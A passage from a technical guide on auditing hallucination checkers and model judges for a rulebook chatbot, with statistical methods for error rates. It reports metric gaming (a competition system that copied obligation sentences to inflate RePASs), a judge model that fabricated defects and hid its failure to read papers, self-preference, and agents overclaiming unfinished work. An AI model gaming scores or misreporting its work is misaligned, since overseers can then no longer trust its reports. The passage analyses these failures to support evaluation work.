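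Test results also depend on how crude the planted errors are. In *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), detectors that compare embeddings easily caught answers swapped in from other questions, with no false alarms. On a collection of fluent, subtle errors, they also flagged every sound answer. The paper calls the subtle errors "real", but Belikova and Rykov class that collection as synthetic because its makers had a model generate the errors on purpose. The result therefore supports the claim that subtle errors are harder to catch more strongly than the claim that natural errors are.

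Lin and colleagues trained a detector only on planted errors, and it found every natural error that experts had marked in real reviews. But a perfect score can be luck when there are few errors. With 20 errors, for example, a detector that misses one in ten on average would still catch them all about 12% of the time.

An intermediate method causes the model to make its own errors. Belikova and Rykov describe a benchmark whose makers withheld the text needed to answer each question, so the model wrote unsupported answers without anyone inserting a mistake. For the insurance rule, the auditor could remove 7.2 from the model's input and have the checker compare the answer with the full rule. This produces realistic omissions, though far more of them than ordinary use would.

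### High scores for bad answers

RePASs, the score built for rulebook answers, rises with entailment and coverage of obligations and falls with contradiction. Two experiments show how poor answers can still score well on it.

*AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) describes a system built to exploit the RePASs score in a competition with 446 test questions. The system used RePASs's own obligation classifier to find the obligation sentences in the retrieved passages, then pasted them together as the answer. In another version, GPT-4o mini reworded each obligation as a reply to the question.

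| Answers | Entailment | Contradiction | Obligation coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied obligations | 0.986 | 0.096 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Human experts | 0.837 | 0.260 | 1.000 | 0.859 |
| GPT-4o baseline | 0.769 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.583 |
| Reworded obligations | 0.375 | 0.110 | 0.423 | 0.562 |

The copied answers beat the experts on entailment and contradiction, two of the score's three terms. Their entailment is nearly perfect because a copied sentence entails itself, and their contradiction is low because rules in the same rulebook seldom conflict. Their coverage is also high because the system copied the same sentences that are used to measure it. The experts covered every obligation, and at least some of the contradictions counted against them were probably false alarms.

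The experts' and GPT-4o's scores come from Gokhan and colleagues, who developed RePASs, and Chasandras and colleagues do not say how many expert answers the scores are based on. The scores also differ from the 0.81 for experts and 0.47 for GPT-4 given earlier, so the exact margins deserve little weight. The copied answers' near-perfect score is much more reliable, because it follows from how the formula works.

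Copying preserves the wording of a rule better than any paraphrase, so it is not a fault in itself. But the formula does not take the question into account. If a policyholder asks whether the insurer can demand documents a second time, this system could copy 7.1 and 7.2, leave out 7.3 and still get a high score.

Chasandras and colleagues also built a more useful system that wrote several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest RePASs. This selection alone raised the system's score from 0.506 to 0.611. Some of that gain may come from better answers, but choosing answers by their score also favours those whose scores are too high. If a supplier has used a checker to train its model or select its answers, the auditor needs a different checker to grade them.

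In the second experiment, the closed-book control, Deußer and colleagues gave two small models the same questions and prompt as before but without the passages, then scored the answers against those passages.

| Model | Passages supplied | Entailment | Contradiction | Obligation coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | No | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Yes | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
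| Teuken (7B) | No | 0.836 | 0.096 | 0.247 | 0.662 |
| Teuken (7B) | Yes | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |

The closed-book answers misstated obligations and cited nothing, yet retrieval raised each composite score by only 0.011. For Qwen, retrieval improved coverage by 0.132 and entailment by 0.011 but worsened contradiction by 0.108. The net gain was 0.035, which the formula divides by three.

Vague answers explain much of this. "An insurer must decide a claim within a set period of receiving proof of loss" follows from 7.1 and contradicts nothing, but it doesn't help the policyholder. The entailment term requires only one supporting source sentence for each answer sentence, and a general statement about regulation usually has one. A specific answer is more likely to be scored as conflicting with some source sentence, whether or not it does.

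The closed-book runs covered 132 questions for Qwen and 89 for Teuken, while the retrieval runs covered 150. Deußer and colleagues therefore call the results indicative, and a gap of 0.011 is too small to measure reliably on samples of this size. But a score that measured faithfulness well should have shown a gap large enough to detect even on 89 questions.

Every audit should include a closed-book control, in which the model answers the same questions without the source documents. This takes only one more run. If the closed-book answers score about as well as the ordinary ones, either the model has memorised the rulebook or the checker cannot detect a bad answer. Experts can tell which by reading a few dozen closed-book answers. Running the checker on passages copied whole from the source takes just as little effort, and shows whether it scores text highly even when it doesn't address the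 question.

### How well model judges agree with experts

Model judges have done better than RePASs in several comparisons with people. Guo and colleagues had three finance experts label 200 examples from FinGround's test set without seeing GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o matched the experts' consensus on 94.1% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.87. The kappa among experts who labelled the whole test set was 0.83, so the model agreed with the consensus about as well as the experts agreed with one another. The 12 disagreements concerned hedged wording (five), figures that a company had later restated (four), and periods that the text left implicit (three).

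The result is encouraging for company filings but less so for rulebooks. Only 5.2% of the claims in the full test set were regulatory, and the labels did not cover whether a rule was binding. GPT-4o also wrote some of the answers it judged.

In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software specifications, two human reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6% of criteria, and a single model judge agreed with a reviewer on 89.9%. Agreement varied more in the health-care review, from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. An auditor therefore can't assume that a new judge will do as well as GPT-4o did on financial claims.

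Judges that agree with humans about equally often can make opposite mistakes. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with human annotators on whether sources supported a claim. GPT-5.2 was strict and flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it treated borderline wording as overstated. Grok 4.1 Fast was lenient. It missed 14 claims that the same annotator had rejected and flagged 6 that the annotator had accepted. A firm most worried about wrong deadlines would prefer the strict judge, even if its experts had to dismiss more false alarms.

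Showing a judge examples that people have labelled can help a lot. Tamber and colleagues used ten summaries of each article, and when FaithJudge assessed one, its prompt included the other nine with the annotators' comments. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the same model's best result without examples. Adding examples mostly raised sensitivity and lowered specificity slightly.

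A firm can copy this method by having experts label several answers to each test question, then giving the judge those labelled answers as examples whenever a new version of the chatbot answers the same questions. The method's original examples came from the same article as the summary under review, though, so the gain would probably be smaller on questions that experts have never labelled.

### Verdicts that change on a second run

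The same judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs, with the model version fixed and the randomness setting at zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the test. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of individual outcomes changed between otherwise identical runs, although the total score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

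In both studies the judge chose the better of two answers, and *Behind Aggregate Scores* deliberately compared two closely matched models. Deciding whether a source supports a claim should produce fewer near-ties. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a judge classified 774 reports by AI agents on unfinished work eight times each, and gave the same classification every time for 91.1% of them. But judges that grade answers one at a time can also be inconsistent. In a spot check for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge graded 82 items twice and gave the same grade both times on only 71.

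Another judge in that study gave yes-or-no verdicts, and its verdict changed only on items where its average probability of a "yes" was close to 50%. This suggests running the judge several times, starting afresh each time, and sending items with split verdicts to an expert. Replying "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check because, according to *Jagged Judges* (2026), judges that changed their verdicts under pressure went from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right.

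When a checker's verdicts change from run to run, the overall error rate is affected less than the decision about any one answer, because many of the changes cancel out. The changes still make it hard to compare models with similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, repeated its judge-based scoring, including faithfulness, ten times and found that the uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

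A checker can also give the same wrong verdict every time. The judges that Shergadwala tested on human-resources texts gave the same verdict in over 99% of repeated runs. But when they checked whether a text met a word limit, their word counts varied so much that the most common one appeared in only about 19% of their explanations. Ordinary software is better suited to counting words, comparing dates and matching quotations.

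### Invented defects and self-preference

A judge given too much to read may report false findings as well as miss errors. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

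| Papers per request | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 3 or 7 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the batches of eight, the model returned tidy tables of defects, with page numbers and explanations, without reporting that it had failed to read the papers. The tables included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster" that appeared in none of the papers. Both resemble the planted phrases in style, so the model seems to have produced the kind of finding the request implied.

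The cause of the collapse is uncertain. Parekh and colleagues supplied the papers as web links, and the model may have failed to open them rather than failed because there was too much text. They ran each condition only once, on one model. In the smaller batches, the model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 reversed claims. This fits the pattern that plausible errors are harder to catch, though the samples are tiny.

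The remedies are simple whichever explanation is right. An auditor can put the source text directly into the prompt, check one answer at a time, and use software to confirm that every passage the judge quotes exists. That last check would have rejected the squirrel and the toaster. An expert still needs to review any finding that matches no planted error, because Parekh and colleagues cite earlier work in which most such findings were real mistakes in the original papers.

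Judges may also err through self-preference, a tendency to favour answers from their own model. Ayyagari cites 2024 work by Panickssery and colleagues showing that models recognise and prefer their own output. Faithfulness checks show less sign of this. When Tamber and colleagues compared judges, o3-mini rated Gemini 2.0 Flash as having the fewest hallucinated responses, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated o3-mini as having the fewest. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that its judge agreed with human annotators about equally well on answers from a Gemini model and a GPT model.

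These checks are small, and a judge that doesn't favour its own model's style could still misread a source in the same way as that model. If both treat "should" as "must", the judge will pass the error. Using a judge from another developer reduces this risk but may not remove it, because different models are trained on much of the same text.

### What human reviewers miss

All these tests compare the checker with experts' labels, but experts also disagree with each other. RAGTruth's annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of marked spans, so a checker that matched one annotator's spans 79% of the time would do about as well as a second annotator.

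People often disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov examined 154 texts that several people had marked, and compared each person's markings with what most of the others had marked. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score was 0.65 with credit for overlapping characters, but 0.29 when the boundaries had to be identical. If one reviewer marks "should" and another marks "should decide", both have found the same error. An auditor should therefore judge a checker by its verdicts on claims or whole answers, and use marked spans only to help experts find the problem.

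Reviewers also overlook errors. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-examined cases where models disagreed with the human labels in existing collections of summaries. They settled on "hallucination" in 34 of 41 cases from one collection and 73 of 100 from another. The models' measured accuracy rose under the corrected labels. Part of this result reflects a stricter standard, because the two reviewers tended to choose "hallucination" at any sign of inconsistency.

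Rechecking only the cases where a single judge and the original reviewer disagreed can also inflate the judge's score. Corrections to those cases can only raise the score, while mistakes the two share go uncorrected. An auditor can avoid this by having experts recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agreed.

### Model judges with expert review, or experts alone

The main argument for a model judge is that it can check every answer. At 15 minutes per answer, one expert would need 500 hours to check 2,000 answers, and would have to start again after every change to the chatbot or the rulebook. A judge can repeat the work overnight, while experts review a sample. The agreement figures also weaken the assumption that an expert working alone would be far more accurate than the judge, at least on claims that can be checked against a short passage.

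The argument for using only experts is that a model judge may miss the errors that matter most. To spot a missing exception, a rule that does not apply or a guidance note presented as binding, a reviewer has to know what the answer should have contained. But the agreement studies mostly tested whether a source supported what an answer stated. Experts can also explain their decisions to a regulator, whereas a model judge's written reasons may change from run to run.

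Reviewing a sample does not fully solve this problem. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 answers contain errors, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 270 answers, of which 80 are wrong, and passes 1,730, of which 20 are wrong. If experts review only the flagged answers, they will not see those 20. If they also review 200 of the passed answers at random, they can expect to find about two errors, too few to show what kind of error the judge tends to miss.

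In the audit that decides whether a chatbot goes into use, experts should therefore label every answer in a test set of a few hundred questions. The judge can grade the same answers, with its verdicts hidden until the experts have finished, and the experts can then reconsider the cases where it disagrees. The firm can also use the experts' labels to validate the judge with little extra work. If the judge catches enough of each kind of material error, the firm can use it to retest new versions of the chatbot and monitor live answers, with experts reviewing all flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. If it misses most omissions, experts have to keep checking the required passages themselves.

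The validation applies only to the judge, prompt and type of document that the firm tested. When a supplier replaces the model behind the judge, the firm should retest the judge on the labelled answers and planted errors before relying on its verdicts.

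## Measuring the error rate and its uncertainty

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of things checked, so it depends on what the auditor counts. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, about 11% of twelve-claim answers contain at least one error ($1 - 0.99^{12}$). In practice, errors tend to cluster in certain answers, so an auditor should count the affected answers directly instead of estimating their number from the claim error rate. For a service that answers customers, the most useful rate is the share of answers with at least one material error, because customers act on whole answers.

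Even that rate can leave out notes that contain errors. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* counts hallucinated notes using two thresholds. A note fails the strict threshold if it contains any unsupported claim, but fails the relaxed one only if more than 5% of its claims are unsupported, so a note with one invented claim among twenty would pass the relaxed threshold.

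### How units and definitions move a rate

Studies of medical summarisation have reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a reporting checklist for such studies. They take the range from a review by Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*. The reviewers thought the studies' evaluations were too weak to compare performance in detail.

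The 1.47% comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Each of the 18 experiments used 25 transcripts, and most of the experiments changed the prompt or the workflow. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

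| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations, which reversed a clinically relevant fact. The other 53 mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that was not in the transcript.

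The two percentages have different denominators. The omission rate is a share of transcript sentences, which averaged 110 per transcript. Many of these were presumably small talk that no note should contain, which makes the omission rate look low. Omissions were a little over twice as common as hallucinations by percentage, but nine times as common per note. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, because a larger share of them were major. This is true of any single error, but the notes contained more than three major omissions for every major hallucination.

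The 1.47% is also an average over very different set-ups, so it is not the error rate of any single system. One experiment, which had the model extract a list of facts before writing, produced 25 major hallucinations in its 25 notes. One of the best experiments produced a single major hallucination. In another, clinicians wrote the notes. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts.

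Other studies count different units. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, split summaries of medical research into facts and had a panel of five models check each fact against the source paper's title and abstract. *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* counted the clues that a model extracted from Korean interview notes, and repeated the test with English translations of the notes. A 2026 test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed in the review *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, counted whole summaries, as did Williams and colleagues' study of emergency notes.

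| Text | Written by | Unit | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care notes | GPT-4, mostly | Sentence | 1.47% |
| Clinical summaries | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Summary | 2% |
| Summaries of cancer research | Ten models | Fact | 9.6% |
| Clues from translated psychiatric notes | Open-source model | Clue | 13.4% |
| Clues from the Korean originals | The same model | Clue | 30.2% |
| Plain-language research summaries | People | Fact | 40.6% |
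| Emergency discharge summaries | GPT-4 | Summary | 42% |

The top and bottom rows both come from the June 2023 release of GPT-4, but their rates differ by a factor of 29, mostly because they use different units. The primary care notes averaged 29 sentences, so if errors were independent, a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence would mean that about 35% of notes contained at least one.

The human writers' 40.6% comes mostly from the definition of a hallucination, which included any fact that the title and abstract did not support, even if it was true. Stenzl and colleagues think these writers added background for lay readers. The two psychiatric rows differ only in the language of the notes, but the rate in one is more than double the rate in the other.

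Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2% also leaves out its commonest fault. In the same test, 25 of its 100 summaries omitted relevant information.

### Building the question set

A firm wants to know how accurately its chatbot will answer the questions customers ask next month. *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the American standards institute NIST, calls this generalised accuracy and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, the performance on one fixed set of questions. Even when a chatbot's score on the fixed set is known, its accuracy on the wider population of questions can be uncertain. That uncertainty can be measured only if the test questions are a fair sample of that population.

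The best source of test questions is a random sample of real enquiries, from call records, emails or a pilot, with the customers' own spelling, missing details and wrong assumptions left in. Questions that the project team makes up tend to resemble the documents, which makes the right passages easier to find. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends test conditions close to real use. It also suggests keeping questions private, because a model that has trained on them may score higher than it would on unseen questions.

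A random sample contains few questions on rare topics, and errors on some of those topics have serious consequences. The auditor can treat such a topic as a separate group, or stratum, and draw extra questions from it. In the invented insurance rule, the obvious choice is written notice of suspected fraud, which extends the insurer's deadline from 30 days to 90.

The set also needs questions that the documents do not answer, such as whether a late insurer owes interest. The chatbot should reply that the rule does not cover the point. These questions show how often the chatbot gives an answer that is not in the documents, and the ordinary ones show how often it refuses when it could have answered.

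Before anyone tunes the system, the auditor should set aside some of the questions, preferably all those on certain documents, and keep them from the developers. Asgari and colleagues, for example, compared each new prompt with a baseline on the same consultations and used the results of one experiment to guide the next, so the winning prompt would probably score worse on new consultations. Once developers have changed the system in response to failures on the held-out questions, the auditor needs new ones.

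### How often to run each question

A model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, the model generated three notes for each of 14 cases, and the number and kinds of errors varied significantly between notes on the same case. Two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons.

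Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this noise from the luck of which questions the auditor drew. If the chatbot gets question $i$ wrong with probability $x_i$, and the auditor runs each of $n$ questions $K$ times, the variance of the measured error rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

Running the model more times on each question reduces only the part of the variance that comes from randomness in its answers. In Miller's example, where the questions' difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second run cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

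Doubling the number of questions halves the whole expression. If expert time is the main cost, the auditor should therefore spend it on new questions and run each one once. Repeated runs are still useful for finding unstable answers. If the model answers a question wrongly one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, so the auditor could run perhaps 100 of the questions five times each.

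Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, just to make results steadier. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour, and customers will use the chatbot at its normal temperature.

### One firm's audit

Suppose an insurer draws 600 questions at random from a year of enquiries and runs each one through the model once. Two experts check the answers and find a material error in 18, or 3.0%. Another 600 questions would have given a slightly different error rate, and a confidence interval shows how different it might be.

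The textbook method uses the standard error, which is $\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97/600}$, or 0.70 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 1.6% to 4.4%. Miller recommends this method for large question sets. It works badly when errors are few, and with no errors it gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which would mean the chatbot can never fail. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a 2025 position paper in which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova advise against the method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

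The Wilson interval avoids the problem by asking which true rates could plausibly have produced the observed one. It includes every rate $p$ for which

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of answers and $z$ is 1.96. Squaring both sides and solving for $p$ gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

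For 18 errors in 600 answers, the interval is 1.9% to 4.7%. It extends further above the 3% estimate than below it because a rate cannot fall below zero. The interval accounts only for chance in which answers were sampled. If the experts missed some errors, or if next year's customers ask harder questions, the true rate could easily lie outside it.

Many medical studies are too small for this kind of precision. In the review by Bednarczyk and colleagues, 18 studies reported the size of their human evaluation, and 10 of those used between 2 and 50 documents. The reviewers cite earlier advice to use at least 130. At a true error rate of 3%, 50 answers would contain one or two errors on average, and 130 would contain about four. The insurer would need about 1,100 answers to reduce the margin to about one percentage point either way.

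### Weighting the strata

Of the 600 questions, 24 concerned fraud notices, and the chatbot got 2 of them wrong. The error rate is 8.3%, but the interval runs from 2% to 26%, which is too wide to be useful. The firm therefore draws another 200 questions on fraud notices and finds 15 more errors.

| Topic | Share of enquiries | Answers checked | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud notices | 4% | 224 | 17 | 7.6% |
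| Everything else | 96% | 576 | 16 | 2.8% |

Simply pooling the rows gives 33 errors in 800 answers, or 4.1%. This overstates the rate customers would experience, because fraud notices make up 28% of the enlarged test but only 4% of enquiries. The correct overall rate weights each stratum by its share of expected use:

$$0.04 \times 7.6\% + 0.96 \times 2.8\% \approx 3.0\%$$

The extra questions barely change the overall figure, but they narrow the interval for the fraud stratum to between 5% and 12%. The firm now has good evidence that the chatbot does worse on these questions than on the rest. It should also keep the stratum rates, because the weights would change if the mix of customer questions changed. If fraud notices rose to 20% of enquiries, the same chatbot would have an overall error rate of 3.7%.

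### Questions that share a document

The Wilson interval assumes that each question gives independent information. Suppose instead that the 600 questions cover 120 provisions, with five questions on each. If the software has split one provision badly, all five answers may be wrong for the same reason. With clusters of equal size $m$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between errors in the same cluster, the variance grows by a factor of

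$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.25, the factor is 2, and the 600 answers give the same precision as 300 independent ones. The interval widens from 1.9–4.7% to 1.6–5.6%.

The correlation has to be estimated from the data because it varies widely. Miller measured it on two reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Accounting for this clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one test and 1.10 times as large on the other. The first test's 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent questions would.

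It is therefore better for an audit to cover many provisions with a few questions each than a few provisions thoroughly, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out in its title. Repeated runs and rewordings of one question also form clusters, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases.

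### When the audit finds no errors

An audit that finds no errors still leaves room for some. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the firm finds no errors in 300 answers, the true rate is probably below about 1%. The firm would need about 3,000 error-free answers to lower the bound to 0.1%, and checking them at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours of expert time.

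The chatbot would also need a true error rate well below the bound to pass such a test reliably. At 0.05%, half the bound, it would answer all 3,000 questions without an error only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 13,000.

In one experiment by Asgari and colleagues, changes to the prompt cut major omissions from 61 to none. But the experiment used only 25 notes, so by the same rule, up to about 11% of notes could still contain a major omission.

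### Correcting a model judge's count

Checking thousands of answers usually requires a model judge, whose raw count of errors is biased. Suppose the insurer's judge grades another 10,000 answers to the same year's enquiries and flags 800 of them, or 8%. In an earlier validation, the judge flagged 40 of the 50 answers that experts had labelled as containing errors (a sensitivity of 0.80) and passed 480 of the 500 they had labelled as sound (a specificity of 0.96).

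The flagged answers are a mixture of real errors that the judge caught and sound answers that it flagged by mistake. With a true error rate of $\theta$, the judge should flag

$$0.80\,\theta + 0.04\,(1-\theta)$$

of all answers. Setting this equal to 0.08 and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{0.08 - 0.04}{0.80 + 0.96 - 1} = \frac{0.04}{0.76} \approx 5.3\%$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for model judges.

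With 10,000 verdicts, the 8% is quite precise. If the sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the interval for the true rate would be 4.6% to 6.0%. But they come from 550 labelled answers, and their uncertainty carries over:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) + \theta^2\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{Se}) + (1-\theta)^2\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{Sp})}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

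Here $\hat p$ is the share of answers flagged, and $Se$ and $Sp$ are the sensitivity and specificity. The interval becomes 2.9% to 7.6%, more than three times as wide. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, even though it was estimated from ten times as many labels as the sensitivity. This is because nearly all the answers are sound, and a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to every sound answer. If the specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.96, the corrected rate would be 4.0%.

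When errors are rare, a firm should therefore devote much of its labelling effort to sound answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for dividing the labels between sound and faulty answers to make the interval as short as possible.

The correction is unreliable when there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studied recommended titles that may not exist in a catalogue. Its specificity estimate for one catalogue was based on three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. The formula is also unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the judge does little better than chance.

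An auditor can get the interval by simulation instead of a formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raised similar points, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Each of 10,000 rounds had four steps:

1. Draw 82 papers at random from the original 82, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the share of pairs that the judge called similar in the drawn papers.
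3. Draw a new sensitivity and specificity at random, from the spread that the size of the labelled set implies.
4. Apply the correction.

The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole papers also accounts for clustering, and the insurer could do the same by drawing whole provisions.

The correction assumes that the judge errs as often on live answers as it did in validation. If the 50 known errors were planted and easier to spot than natural ones, the judge's real sensitivity is lower than measured. At a sensitivity of 0.60, the corrected rate would be 7.1%.

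The intervals also treat the judge and its prompt as fixed. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring the choice of judge and prompt wording made standard errors 53–70% too small in two applications. Grading more answers does not fix this, because the same judge and prompt influence every verdict. A small pilot with several judges and prompts can show how much the choice matters.

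### Combining expert labels with the judge's verdicts

The insurer now has two estimates of the error rate for the same enquiries. One is 3.0%, from 600 expert labels, and the other is 5.3%, from 10,000 corrected verdicts. Their intervals overlap, so they are compatible, but neither estimate uses all the evidence.

Prediction-powered inference combines the two. It starts from the experts' rate and adjusts it according to whether the judge found the larger set worse than the audited one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the version known as PPI++:

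$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{cal}}$ is the error rate that experts found in the audited answers, $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of those answers that the judge flags, and $\hat p_{\text{test}}$ is the share it flags in the larger set. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge.

Suppose the judge flags 38 of the 600 audited answers, or 6.3%, made up of 14 of the 18 real errors and 24 sound answers. It flagged 8% of the larger set, so the 600 questions were probably a little easier than average. The value of $\lambda$ that minimises the variance is about 0.34, which gives

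$$3.0\% + 0.34 \times (8.0\% - 6.3\%) \approx 3.6\%$$

with an interval of about 2.4% to 4.8%. The standard error falls from 0.70 to 0.60 points, the same gain as labelling another 200 answers. That is useful but modest, because most of this judge's flags are false alarms. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the standard error would rise to 0.91 points, and the firm would do better to ignore the judge altogether. The gain grows as the judge's verdicts track the experts' more closely.

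A firm can reuse the judge's sensitivity and specificity for a new version of the chatbot, provided the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new answers, whereas prediction-powered inference needs fresh expert labels for each version. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two sets of data in a third way, a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate that models the failure rate together with the judge's rates of correct and false flags.

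### Comparing two systems on the same questions

Suppose the insurer tests a cheaper model on the same 600 questions. It makes 30 material errors (5.0%), compared with the current model's 18 (3.0%). Treating these as two separate samples gives a difference of 2.0 points with an interval of −0.2 to 4.2, so the difference could be due to chance.

But the two models answered the same questions, and some questions are hard for both. Suppose both fail on 12, only the current model fails on 6, and only the cheaper one fails on 18. The 12 shared failures don't show which model is better, so Miller recommends calculating the difference question by question. Each question scores 1 if only the cheaper model fails, −1 if only the current one fails, and 0 otherwise. The average is still 2.0 points, but the standard error falls from 1.13 to 0.81. The interval is 0.4 to 3.6, so the cheaper model is probably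 worse.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions such a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the scores for single questions. In this example $v$ is 0.04, so detecting a two-point gap reliably would take about 780 questions. The insurer was a little lucky to find it with 600.

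Comparing more systems raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. Six systems make 15 pairs, and if each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 54%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) addresses this with a single statistical model for all the systems and questions, tested on six language models and 1,497 shared questions. A simpler and stricter remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of pairs.

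### Reporting errors by kind and severity

A firm cannot tell what to fix from a single error rate. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of reports on stroke treatment, four models each had a hallucination rate of 23–25%. Three quarters of the hallucinations concerned two details: which vessel the doctors had reopened and which side of the body it was on. A developer can check those two details far more easily than a whole report.

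The insurer could break down its 18 errors like this, with each answer classed by its most serious error:

| Kind | Answers | Rate | 95% interval | Could cost the customer the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 9 | 1.5% | 0.8–2.8% | 3 |
| Distortion | 6 | 1.0% | 0.5–2.2% | 2 |
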